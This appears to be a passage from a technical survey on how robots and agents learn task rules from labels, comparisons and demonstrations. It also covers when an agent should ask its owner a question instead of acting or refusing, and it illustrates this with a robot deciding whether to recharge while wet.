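Stopping when only one automaton is left guarantees the right answer only if the agent's class of automata contains the intended rule. Roy and Huang prove that, in that case, their learner needs at most n − 1 questions, where n is the number of distinct behaviours in the class. In their experiments, they limited formula size to just above the size of the target, using information a real agent wouldn't have. A robot that considers only two-state machines can eliminate all but one after three questions and still be left with a machine that ruins the task. Before stopping, it should at least check whether a machine with one or two more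 states fits the data but disagrees with the one that remains.

Often the agent only needs to know which action to take. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making (2014)* groups hypotheses into decision regions, each containing all hypotheses under which a particular action succeeds. The regions may overlap, and testing stops once all remaining hypotheses lie in one region.

Suppose the robot has crossed two water tiles and can reach both a dryer and the charger. Four of its five candidate rules accept wwdr. If it asks about wwdr and the owner says yes, drying off and then recharging satisfies all four rules, so it can stop asking without knowing which one is right. The question about dr splits the five rules more evenly, but a no would leave two rules that require different actions, and the robot would have to ask again.

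If the person answers no to wwdr, the only remaining rule would be that the number of earlier events must be even. That rule would make the robot recharge while wet, which would suggest that three states are too few.

Shehab and colleagues stop asking only when one machine remains, not counting renamed copies, and they acknowledge that this may be stricter than necessary. They suggest stopping once all the candidates are policy-equivalent, but their method does not yet test for this. Policy equivalence is also a demanding standard, since it requires the same action probabilities after every possible history. The robot by the dryer needed only one plan that worked under every remaining rule. But a shared plan settles only the present situation, and the robot may have to ask more questions the next time it gets wet.

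Stopping when no dispute can occur falls between these two. It covers every route through the present environment, but not other environments. In a simulated taxi task, Roy and Huang's learner could not distinguish "reach the destination" from "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination", because delivery was impossible without a pickup, so it did not ask which one the teacher meant. In the environments where it ran, the learner discarded about 300 such indistinguishable alternatives per run without asking a question.

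This rule requires a complete search of what can happen. If the agent has only tried random episodes, it may have missed the dispute, as random testing did for most of the wrong hypotheses in those environments. Bongard and Lipson make a similar point about their program, which evolves its questions. If it finds no trace on which its candidates disagree, the candidates may all be right, but the search may also have failed, or part of the target may be impossible to observe.

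Using up the question budget does not resolve the remaining disputes about the task, but a budget is still a reasonable way to limit how much an agent bothers its owner, provided that the agent records those disputes. If the agent returns only the smallest remaining automaton, as the L\*LM loop does, that record is lost, and an accepted trace that the owner approved looks the same as one that nobody checked.

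Stopping early may also save very few questions. Compared with checking every rival, Roy and Huang's limit of three rivals saved at most 2.5 questions per run with arbitrary traces and 3.8 in the environments. When the smallest rivals were checked first, the limit left the learner with the wrong rule in half of the environment runs.

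## When is a question worth more than acting or refusing?

A wet robot at the charger has three options. It can recharge, as the minimal machine allows, it can refuse, as the conservative machine requires, or it can ask its owner about wr. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the owner forbids the ordering
- g, the gain from acting if the owner allows it
- L, the loss from acting if the owner forbids it
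- c, the cost of asking

Suppose the owner always answers correctly. Asking lowers the robot's payoff by c whatever the answer, and the robot acts only after a yes, which has probability 1 − p.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)g − pL |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Ask | (1 − p)g − c |

Asking beats acting when c < pL, which means p > c/L. It beats refusing when (1 − p)g > c, which means p < 1 − c/g. So asking is best when c/L < p < 1 − c/g. This range exists only if c/L < 1 − c/g, which rearranges to c < gL/(g + L).

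With g = 10, L = 100 and c = 1, the robot should ask when p is between 0.01 and 0.9:

| p | Act | Refuse | Ask | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.45 | 0 | 8.95 | act |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0 | 8.5 | ask |
| 0.5 | −45 | 0 | 4 | ask |
| 0.95 | −94.5 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |

A robot that could not ask would act if p were below g/(g + L), here about 0.09, and refuse otherwise. Before we subtract c, an answer is worth pL if the robot would have acted, because it may prevent harm, and (1 − p)g if the robot would have refused, because it may recover a missed gain. The answer is worth most at the threshold, where both values are about 9.09, so the robot should never ask if c exceeds that. At p = 0.5, where the answer carries the most information, it is worth only 5.

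In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call this quantity expected regret and note that it equals the expected value of perfect information, a standard idea in decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) builds a policy for conversational agents on the same comparison. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and commits to an action when no question is worth its cost. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Authorisation matters because an owner may want to approve a risky recharge even when the robot is almost sure of the answer.

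The choice among acting, asking, and doing nothing goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing if the user probably didn't want an appointment, went ahead if the user probably did, and asked if the probability was in between. Users could set the two probability thresholds directly, without putting numbers on gains and losses.

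### What the gain and the loss include

A robot that refuses one route may still be able to take another. In the earlier example, the route through the water takes four moves and the dry route takes six, so g is two moves. If the loss is equivalent to 100 moves, the robot should never spend more than 1.96 moves to get an answer, at least for a single trip. When a safe detour is this short, the robot may as well take it. But if the dryer is broken and the battery is almost empty, g is the value of a working robot. With g = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, asking is worthwhile up to p = 0.999.

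The loss L also depends on what happens after the mistake. If recharging while wet destroys the robot, L includes all the work the robot would have done later. If the owner can undo the mistake with less trouble than a question causes, L is below c, and the robot should never ask.

The robot can also reuse an answer in many episodes. Suppose wr occurs n times and the robot would not notice the harm, perhaps because wet recharges slowly corrode the contacts. Acting every time is then worth n[(1 − p)g − pL], while asking once is worth n(1 − p)g − c. Reusing the answer therefore has the same effect as dividing c by n.

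However, if the first wet recharge visibly fails, the robot can stop and lose L only once. Acting is then worth n(1 − p)g − pL, and asking is better only when p > c/L, for any n.

| Case | Ask when p is between | Never ask once c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | 0.01 and 0.9 | 9.09 |
| 100 episodes, harm unnoticed | 0.0001 and 0.999 | 909 |
| 100 episodes, robot stops after one failure | 0.01 and 0.999 | 90.9 |

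In the last case, a robot that can't ask should try one wet recharge unless p is above 0.91, because a hundred possible gains outweigh one loss. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a blown fuse, but not if the attempt could destroy the robot.

### Where p comes from

The robot's five traces do not determine p. One way to assign it a value is to use the simplicity prior from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, which weights each task by e^(−size), where size is the length of the task's description.

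For the robot, such a prior can make p extremely small. Describing a transition that changes the state requires naming a state, an event and the next state. With three states and three events, each name takes 2 bits, for a total of 6. With two states, the total is 4. Up to the first recharge, the two-state machine has one such transition, which takes 4 bits, and the three-state machine has three, which take 18. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, p for the strict rule is about 0.00006. (The other three-state rules that reject wr need more transitions and add almost nothing.) This is far below 0.01, so the robot recharges wet without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if the loss were more than 16,000 times the burden of the question. With weights of e^(−size), p would be smaller still.

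The length of the description also depends on the robot's sensors. If a detector reports dry and wet recharges as separate events, the strict rule becomes four bits shorter than the lenient one, because it needs only one transition that changes the state while the lenient rule needs two. As a result, p rises to 0.94 and the robot refuses without asking, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed.

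Another way is to take p as the share of candidates that reject the ordering. The result then depends on which candidates the robot counts:

| Source of p | p for wr | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the eight smallest machines | 0 | act |
| Description length, one recharge event | 0.00006 | act |
| Equal weight on the five rules that three states allow | 0.8 | ask |
| Description length, separate wet and dry recharge events | 0.94 | refuse |

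A small sample of automata can also miss the ones that reject wr. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* lists the 20 smallest consistent automata and draws one at random, favouring shorter descriptions. A robot could estimate p from such draws, but if automata that reject wr held 1% of the weight, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 automata in a sample of 20 accepted it. The robot would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of including one that rejects it.

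A simplicity prior is reasonable for choosing which automaton to try first, but it seems a poor basis for deciding not to ask. It measures how hard a rule is to write down, whereas p should reflect how often owners object. LookOut estimated its probability from data about users. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from what the user did. The robot could similarly use a record of how owners had answered comparable questions. If 3 owners out of 60 had forbidden a similar shortcut, a p of about 0.05 would be defensible, and the robot should ask.

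### Rules that do without a probability

If nobody can defend a value for p, the robot can compare worst cases instead. The simplest such rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Acting can lose 100, asking always loses at least 1, and refusing loses nothing, so the robot always refuses, even if the loss from asking is reduced to almost zero.

Minimax regret works better here. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result the robot could have had if it had known the answer:

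| Option | Regret if allowed | Regret if forbidden | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, so it asks whenever c is less than both g and L. This limit is 10, slightly above the 9.09 from the earlier calculation. The difference disappears if the robot may also choose at random between acting and refusing. If it acts with probability 1/11, its expected regret is 9.09 in either case, so a question is worth asking only if c is below 9.09.

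However, minimax regret gives a far-fetched candidate as much influence as a plausible one. If the number of states is unlimited, some consistent automaton rejects every unseen trace, so the robot would ask about every new ordering whose possible gain and loss both exceeded the burden of asking. The rule therefore needs a limited set of plausible candidates, and choosing that set again requires a judgement about what is likely.

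*Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026) applies worst-case regret to teams of robots that know their task but only part of the map. It measures regret against the best policy in hindsight and takes the worst case over the possible maps. The same method could cover an uncertain task if we replaced the maps with candidate automata. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* also uses worst cases, along with a fixed penalty for each kind of question, but only to choose the next question. Its algorithm keeps asking until it identifies the task and has no option to act without an answer.

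### Planning when several rules may be right

An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by finding a plan that satisfies all the likely rules. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, studied agents that have a probability for each of several possible rules. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "do not place the bowl until you have placed the plate". They proposed four criteria for choosing a plan:

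- *Most likely* satisfies the single most probable rule.
- *Maximum coverage* satisfies as many rules as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* satisfies rules with the greatest total probability.
- *Chance constrained* keeps the most probable rules until their total reaches 1 − δ, ignores the rest, and weighs those it kept by probability.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the lenient rule and 0.05 to the strict rule. Under *most likely*, wr is acceptable. Under *maximum coverage* and *minimum regret*, the robot dries off first, because wdr satisfies both rules. Under *chance constrained*, the robot drops the strict rule at δ = 0.1 and keeps it at δ = 0.01.

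*Minimum regret* is an average rather than a worst-case rule, despite its name. It scores 1 for satisfying a rule and −1 for breaking it, so wr scores an average of 1 − 2p. In the version that the researchers used for training, an unfinished task scores 0, so a robot with no dryer would recharge wet whenever p was below 0.5. This is the same as the earlier calculation with g = L and no option to ask. If L were ten times g, the robot would recharge wet only when p was below 0.09.

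The researchers tested the criteria on a robot arm that set a table with eight objects. Two plates and a bowl had to be placed in a fixed order, which left 6,720 valid orders. The robot used 30 human demonstrations to assign probabilities to 25 possible formulas, and the correct one was only the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Violations in 20 runs on the robot | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
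|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, so an agent that acted on it broke the rule about half the time. Considering even a short list of alternatives removed almost all the violations but reduced variety, as the *minimum regret* policy used fewer than a third of the valid orders. This is good evidence against acting on only the most likely candidate when a plan exists that satisfies the others too. The robot has such a plan only while it can reach a dryer.

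If the candidates conflict, the criteria can give opposite results. In one of the paper's examples, a rule with probability 0.8 conflicts with two others whose probabilities total 0.2. *Maximum coverage* satisfies the two unlikely rules, and *minimum regret* satisfies the likely one. A question would help most in such cases, but the 2019 method provides no way to ask one.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) added questions for a teacher. If a teacher is available, the robot carries out the task in a way that has as close as possible to a 0.5 probability of being acceptable, and the teacher judges the result. Otherwise, the robot follows the *minimum regret* criterion.

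This is one of the few methods tested with real people. Fifteen participants taught the robot in person and twelve taught it remotely. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three executions that the robot chose. The robot then set the table correctly in every test run. Every participant used the same method, so the study doesn't show whether the robot's choice of questions helped. In simulation, questions chosen this way gave beliefs closer to the true rule than random questions or further demonstrations did.

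The robot asks by carrying out the disputed ordering. This is fine for cutlery, but to ask about wr, the robot would have to recharge while wet. Like the even-split rule, the method ignores the burden of asking and the size of the loss.

Some later work handles other kinds of uncertainty. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) covers planning for a known rule when some risks have probabilities and others do not. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with uncertainty about what happened in the demonstrations. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is closer to the robot's problem because it turns an ambiguous instruction into several candidate formulas and an unambiguous one into a single formula. A robot could use these formulas as its candidates, but it would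 still need probabilities and losses to decide whether to ask.

### Asking ahead or on the way

The robot can ask about wr before it sets out, or wait until it is wet. Waiting avoids questions about situations that never arise, but a question in the middle of a task may be a greater burden. If q is the probability that the situation arises, asking ahead has the lower expected burden when its burden is less than q times that of asking later.

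In the earlier example, a robot that makes four moves along the edge of a pool has about a 12% chance of being blown in. For one trip, it should ask ahead only if a later question would be more than about eight times as burdensome. Over 20 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 92%, so it should ask ahead even if a later question would be only slightly more burdensome.

If the owner will be out of reach later, the robot has to compare asking now with never asking. With p = 0.05, the answer is worth 5 if the robot falls in. Before a single trip, it is worth 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, which is too little to justify a question. Before 20 trips, it is worth at least 4.6, and the robot should ask.

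A question can also come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured this by supplying missing information to language-model agents at fixed points in more than 6,000 runs of long tasks, instead of letting the agents ask. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that received any kind of clarification after the midpoint did worse than agents that never asked. The robot's timing would be different, because information about wr keeps its full value until the robot recharges and then has none for the current episode.

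A compromise is to ask before setting out, but only about matters that affect the current plan. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a search-and-rescue drone that is unsure which obstacles it can pass. The drone works out the best route under each combination of answers, then finds the least burdensome series of questions that leaves only one route. It never asks about an obstacle that no candidate route crosses.

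In their simulations, each query cost 10 plus 1 for every object in it. Asking about two obstacles together therefore costs 12, and asking separately costs 11 or 22, depending on whether the second question is needed. Asking separately costs less on average only if the chance of needing the second question is below 1 in 11. By the same reasoning, a robot that asks its owner about wr should usually ask about dr at the same time, if dr could affect its plan.

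*TATIC* (2026) describes a robot that checks for ambiguity while it works. A monitor checks the task's current state and history, and flags a possible query when two next targets are both admissible. This finds ambiguity when it matters, but a wet robot may be far from its owner by then.

### Waiting for the answer

A question is less worthwhile when the owner is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying a person, taking up the person's time to answer, and each period the task stays unfinished. In its model, the person is available in each period with a fixed probability.

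Suppose notifying the owner and getting an answer together add 1 to c, and each period of waiting adds 0.5. An owner who is available a tenth of the time takes ten periods to answer on average, so c is 6 and the robot should ask only when p is between 0.06 and 0.4. If the owner is available a twentieth of the time, c is 11 and the robot should never ask.

This assumes that the robot sits idle while it waits. If it can clean dry floor instead, the wait wastes much less time. Wang and colleagues show that having other work can lead an agent to ask sooner, since it can do that work while the person answers. The agent can also look for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. Suppose there is an even chance that the charger's manual covers wet robots and that, if it does, each search finds the passage half the time. The chance that the next search succeeds is 0.25 at first,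 0.17 after one failure and 0.1 after two, so the robot should soon stop searching and rely on its owner.

When several robots share one owner, each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone gives the best order of questions. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that answers are always right and that the agents know the relevant probabilities.

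Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, argue that an agent must choose its question together with what it does while it waits for the answer. A wet robot could wait at a point close to both the dryer and the charger, so that either answer leaves it with a short trip. It should not dock before the answer comes, because it may be unable to undo that step. If it can reach the dryer before it expects an answer, it can dry off and withdraw the question, unless the answer would be useful on later trips. It also needs a deadline, after which it heads for the dryer while it still has enough charge to get there.

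The value of a question also depends on whether the person is free to attend to it. Horvitz found that LookOut's users wanted time to read a message before the program offered help, and more time for longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message. A robot could likewise hold a non-urgent question until its owner has finished a phone call.

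### Which parts of the rule have been tested

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied how people decide whether to ask. In one experiment, 125 participants answered questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know the customer's tastes, they tended to list all the options if there were few and to ask a question back if there were many. In a second experiment, 120 participants rated what they would do after a request that might be ambiguous. A mistake could be minor, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

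Some ambiguity raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third possibility raised it no further. More serious mistakes raised it by about 4.5 points. Both effects are in the direction that the calculation predicts, although the effect of more serious mistakes was surprisingly weak. The situations were imagined, and the results describe people's own choices to ask, so they don't show how people would like a robot to choose.

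*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison between asking and acting in language-model assistants, with a language model playing the user. On a household planning benchmark, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat always asking by about six percentage points. In a separate question-answering task where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often found no benefit in asking first, as the calculation predicts when L is small.

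Fang and colleagues tested whether an agent can safely skip questions that don't affect its plan. On a real drone with three spoken commands, planning without questions succeeded in a third of cases. Asking about every uncertainty succeeded every time, with an average of 2.7 questions. Asking only the questions that affected the plan also succeeded every time, with an average of 1.3. But the drone had to keep asking until only one route remained, however small the remaining risk, so the experiment did not test the lower limit c/L.

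Of these studies, only the 2020 table-setting study had people judge orders of events, and it set no penalty for questions and no particular loss for mistakes. A direct test of the full rule would give people a robot with a disputed ordering, vary p, L and c, and compare the three-option choice with always asking, always refusing and always trusting the smallest machine.

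## Should the agent ask for a label, a comparison or a demonstration?

When a question about wr is worth asking, the robot can request a label ("may I go from the water straight to the charger?"), a comparison ("is it better to go straight to the charger or to dry off first?") or a demonstration ("please drive me from the water to the charger"). A label is the most direct because either answer settles wr. A comparison may be easier to answer, but many answers don't settle wr. A demonstration often doesn't settle it either, although it can reveal a rule that none of the robot's candidates contains.

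### What each answer rules out

A label on wr rules out every candidate that gives wr the opposite verdict. Learning from comparisons requires the extra assumption that the owner ranks an acceptable trace above an unacceptable one whenever they can compare the two. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* writes this as x ⪯ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y), where x ⪯ y means that the owner ranks y at least as high as x, and φ is 1 for acceptable traces and 0 for the rest. What the robot learns then depends on which trace it compares with wr.

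| Request | Answer | What the robot learns about wr |
|---|---|---|
| Label wr | yes | acceptable |
| Label wr | no | unacceptable |
| Compare wr with wdr, a known success | wr is better, or they are equally good | acceptable |
| Compare wr with wdr, a known success | wdr is better | nothing |
| Compare wr with w, which did not complete the task | w is better, or they are equally good | unacceptable |
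| Compare wr with w, which did not complete the task | wr is better | nothing |
| Demonstrate, starting in the water | the owner drives straight to the charger | acceptable, unless the owner slipped |
| Demonstrate, starting in the water | the owner visits the dryer first | nothing, unless the dryer was out of the way |

Even both comparisons together can fail to separate a lenient owner from a strict one, in which case only a label can. Suppose the owner ranks wdr above wr and wr above w. A lenient owner who slightly prefers dry contacts would give this ranking. So would a strict owner who considers a wet recharge unacceptable but would still rather have a damp, charged robot than one with a flat battery.

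The robot can also ask the owner to compare two traces when it knows the verdict on neither. Of the five rules that three states allow, the intended rule accepts dr and rejects wwr, while the rule that requires an even number of earlier events does the opposite. Preferring dr rules out the even-number rule, preferring wwr rules out the intended rule, and judging the two equally good rules out both. A strict owner would prefer dr, leaving four of the five rules, whereas a label on dr would have left three.

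Comparisons can't replace labels completely, because every ranking fits both a machine that accepts everything and a machine that accepts nothing. The robot needs labels to find where the acceptable traces stop in a ranking. If the owner ranked all fifteen orders in which the robot can recharge after at most three other events, four labels would be enough to find that point. But no method can always sort fifteen items with fewer than 41 comparisons, so asking for fifteen labels would probably be less trouble.

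The assumption also fails if the owner misunderstands the robot's question. Going straight to the charger takes four moves and drying off first takes eight, so a strict owner who thinks the robot is asking about speed will say that wr is better. The robot would conclude that it may recharge wet. It should ask which result the owner prefers overall.

### How many comparisons replace a label?

The 2023 method mixes labels and comparisons according to how much effort each takes to answer. It calculates the total effort as a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons), and the person who answers can set a and b. If a is four times b, the learner should ask for up to four extra comparisons to avoid one label.

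In each round, the learner takes two automata that still fit and collects up to four traces on which they differ. From these it picks one label question and one comparison, preferring in each case the question that would leave the fewest candidates after the least helpful answer. It then chooses between the two with a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns from past results which of several options to try. The score for each option, where lower is better, is

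loss = (cost of this question ÷ the larger of a and b) × (candidates left ÷ candidates before).

The bandit uses two rules. A pessimistic rule rates each question by its worst answer, leaving out "I can't compare them", which never makes progress. A historical rule rates each kind of question by how well it has done so far, so it favours labels if the person can seldom compare two traces. The bandit gives more weight to whichever rule has done better, then picks a question at random using that rule's probabilities.

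This score can rank a comparison that eliminates no candidates above a label that halves them. This happens whenever a label costs more than twice as much as a comparison. For example, if a label costs 4 and a comparison costs 1, the label scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the comparison scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, where lower is better. The learner still finishes, because the random choice gives labels some chance in every round, but it may ask for many pointless comparisons first.

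The researchers tested the method on the drying rule, with a robot that already knew to avoid lava and reach a charger. The simulated oracle's random ranking respected the assumption and left about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. The oracle answered equivalence queries with a random trace that the proposed automaton misclassified. As the researchers doubled the penalty for requesting a label, the learner asked for about 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it avoided. At that rate, the exchange saves effort only if a comparison takes less than half as much effort as a label.

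On this task, the mixed method and L\* each used 2 equivalence queries, but the mixed method asked more questions in total. When a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, the mixed method could use fewer than the 11 labels L\* needed.

Replacing a label took many more comparisons on some other tasks. The researchers also used the Tomita languages, seven small automata that serve as a standard test. The table shows four of them, with a label given a weight of 8 and a comparison a weight of 1. It leaves out equivalence queries, which were equally frequent with and without comparisons.

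| Language | Labels, if the learner asks only for labels | Labels in the mixed method | Comparisons in the mixed method | Cost with labels only | Cost of the mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

With these query costs, mixing reduced the total cost for five of the seven languages and raised it for languages 4 and 7. When a label cost the same as a comparison, mixing raised the total for all seven. The simulated rankings were also unusually helpful. For example, the program ranked rejected traces higher if they had taken longer to reach permanent failure, a difference that a real owner might not notice.

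The case for comparisons therefore depends on how much easier people find them, but the 2023 experiments did not involve people. The paper cites three earlier studies in which people compared items more reliably than they judged single ones. However, two of these concern alternatives to rating scales, one of them for medical images, and a rating is harder to give than a yes or no about a recharge. For wr, the owner would have to think about two traces instead of one, so I expect the advantage to be small.

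### Learning without asking for labels

Hsiung and colleagues go further with REMAP, a version of L\* that replaces membership queries with comparisons. REMAP fills its table with unknowns where L\* would record verdicts. It asks the teacher to compare pairs of sequences, sorts the sequences by the answers, and gives the same unknown to sequences that the teacher ranks equally. Once the table is ready, a solver replaces the unknowns with outputs that respect the ranking, and REMAP asks the teacher whether the resulting machine is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample with its correct output, so the learner still receives some labels.

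REMAP makes a stronger assumption than the 2023 study. The teacher must be able to compare any two sequences, and must rank them as equal if and only if the machine gives them the same output. With only two outputs, the owner would have to be indifferent between r and wdr, although wdr takes longer. If the owner said that wdr was better than wr, REMAP would classify wr as unacceptable, while the 2023 method would infer nothing from that answer. REMAP would therefore learn the wrong rule from a lenient owner who merely prefers dry contacts.

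More output classes would help. Hsiung and colleagues suggest ordered classes such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. An owner could then rank wr below wdr and still tolerate wr, but the robot would also need to know which classes the owner tolerates.

Under this assumption, REMAP is guaranteed to learn the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers every question correctly. It needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries for a machine with n states and k possible outputs, which is four for the robot's three-state machine. The number of comparisons grows roughly as N ln N, where N is the number of sequences in the table, because the algorithm has to sort them. For 1,000 sequences, the curve that Hsiung and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 1,460 comparisons, while L\* would need 1,000 labels.

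In tests on 14 simulated tasks with programs as teachers, REMAP always learned the right reward machine when the teacher checked each proposal exactly. When the teacher checked only a random sample of sequences, REMAP succeeded more often as the sample grew. Comparisons can therefore provide enough information to identify a reward machine, but a person who had to answer over a thousand of them would probably give up or become inconsistent.

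### What a demonstration leaves open

Suppose the owner takes the controls while the robot is wet, drives it to the dryer and then to the charger. The robot has seen wdr, which it already knew to be acceptable. Both machines accept that trace, so the demonstration rules out neither of them. (If the owner started on dry floor, the robot might see only r.)

The demonstration becomes informative if the owner passed up an easier route. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, turns this idea into a procedure:

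1. Choose a small automaton that fits the labels so far. At the start there are no labels.
2. Work out how a capable but imperfect agent would behave if that automaton described the task.
3. Find a point where the demonstrator did something surprising, and a path that leaves the demonstration there. Choose a path whose verdict, if reversed, would make the demonstrator's behaviour less surprising.
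4. Add the reversed verdict as a conjectured label and repeat, returning every so often to one of the best sets of labels found earlier.

The surprise that DISS weighs against an automaton's description length is −ln P, where P is the probability of the demonstration under that automaton.

A simple case shows how much evidence a detour can provide. Suppose every move works as intended and a wet robot has 100 routes to the charger, only one of which passes the dryer. The model of the demonstrator gives each acceptable route a weight of e^λ, with λ set to 10 by the researchers, and each unacceptable route a weight of 1. Under the two-state machine, all 100 routes are acceptable, so the dryer route has a probability of 1/100 and a surprise of 4.6. Under the three-state machine, only the dryer route is acceptable, so it has a probability of 99.6% and almost no surprise.

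In the encoding from the previous section, the three-state machine takes 14 more bits to describe. Three such demonstrations reduce the surprise by 13.8, which is not quite enough to offset this, and four reduce it by 18.4. A real map can have far more than 100 routes, so a single detour may be enough. But if every route to the charger ran through the dryer, both machines would predict the same behaviour, and no number of demonstrations could distinguish them.

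DISS found the drying rule in two experiments. In the first, it started with the parts of the task about the lava and the charger, received a single unfinished demonstration, and needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. In the second, it received two complete demonstrations and had to learn the whole task. It found better automata than a search that listed automata from smallest to largest, and it found them faster. The demonstrations were paths from the paper's own example, so the experiments do not show how well DISS would interpret real people's detours.

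The learned automata still differed from the true task, mainly in what they accepted after a recharge. These differences hardly affected behaviour in that grid within the 15-step limit, and many of the rival automata had exactly the same score. The researchers regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in one workspace, only prior knowledge or another source of information can separate them. For example, a demonstrator in a building without lava cannot show that the robot must avoid lava.

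DISS can also misread a detour. An owner might visit the dryer out of habit, or because they like the robot dry, and not mind if it recharges wet. A simpler failure can occur when two actions have the same effect. DISS may treat the one the demonstrator did not use as a shortcut to forbid, and mark the demonstrated path as a failure. The researchers propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

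An important advantage of demonstrations is that they can show the robot something it has not considered. The robot can ask for a label or a comparison involving wr only if it has already thought of wr, and it has no reason to do so based on its eight smallest machines. A surprising detour in a demonstration can bring wr to its attention. The robot could then ask the owner whether the detour was necessary, instead of trusting its own conjecture.

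### Answering a question by trying it

A demonstrator can also answer a membership query by carrying out the sequence. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner uses L\* to choose sequences of subgoals. The demonstrator attempts each one, and feedback from the environment shows whether it completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations of the same sequence. If the sequence is impossible, the answer is no.

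The learner then uses the automaton and the demonstrations to learn a reward function, and tests a policy based on that reward function. If the policy completes the task too rarely, the learner searches simulated runs for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong, and L\* continues with that sequence. This test and search replace the equivalence query, which people find hard to answer.

The method learned the right automaton for three simulated navigation tasks, in at most three rounds each. In the hardest task, a flying vehicle had to visit region types 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in that order, and any deviation meant failure. An intermediate automaton was too permissive, like the robot's two-state machine. It accepted 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, in which the vehicle deviates at the second step and then starts again. In ten new environments, the final policy completed the task 96% of the time, compared with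 11% for a method that tracked only which region types the vehicle had visited.

This kind of answer has two drawbacks for wr. Getting it would mean trying the wet recharge, as with the table-setting robot. The rule for impossible sequences is also risky, because it treats a sequence that can't happen in one place as one that doesn't complete the task. If a dry robot couldn't reach the dryer in one building, the learner would record dr as a failure, and in another building it might refuse to recharge a dry robot that had rolled over a drying tile. Leaving impossible sequences unlabelled would be safer.

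### Combining demonstrations with labels

More demonstrations can make a learner more confident without making it more accurate. Shah and colleagues found this in the simulations that preceded their table-setting study. Their learner treats a successful demonstration that satisfies both a strict rule and a loose one as stronger evidence for the strict rule. Each demonstration that meets an extra condition doubles the odds in favour of the rule that includes it. If five demonstrations all place the fork first by coincidence, the odds of a rule that requires this, relative to one that does not, become 32 times what they were at the start.

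Labels can correct this. In one of the paper's examples, the robot is unsure whether it must place a plate before the bowl. Placing both in that order satisfies either rule, so demonstrating it can't show that the plate is optional. The robot therefore places only the bowl and asks whether the result is acceptable. A yes favours the rule that makes the plate optional, and a no the rule that requires it.

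In the simulations, learners that asked for labels on one to six uncertain executions were about as confident afterward as learners that saw the same number of extra demonstrations. The learners that asked for labels were also more accurate, and their advantage grew with the number of executions. The simulated teacher always answered correctly.

In the study with real people, the robot made no mistakes in its final tests, but the rule it rated most likely was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 participants. With the other 11, it succeeded partly because it planned for several possible rules at once. Good behaviour at one table is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned the right rule, and a robot that had to work elsewhere might need to ask more questions.

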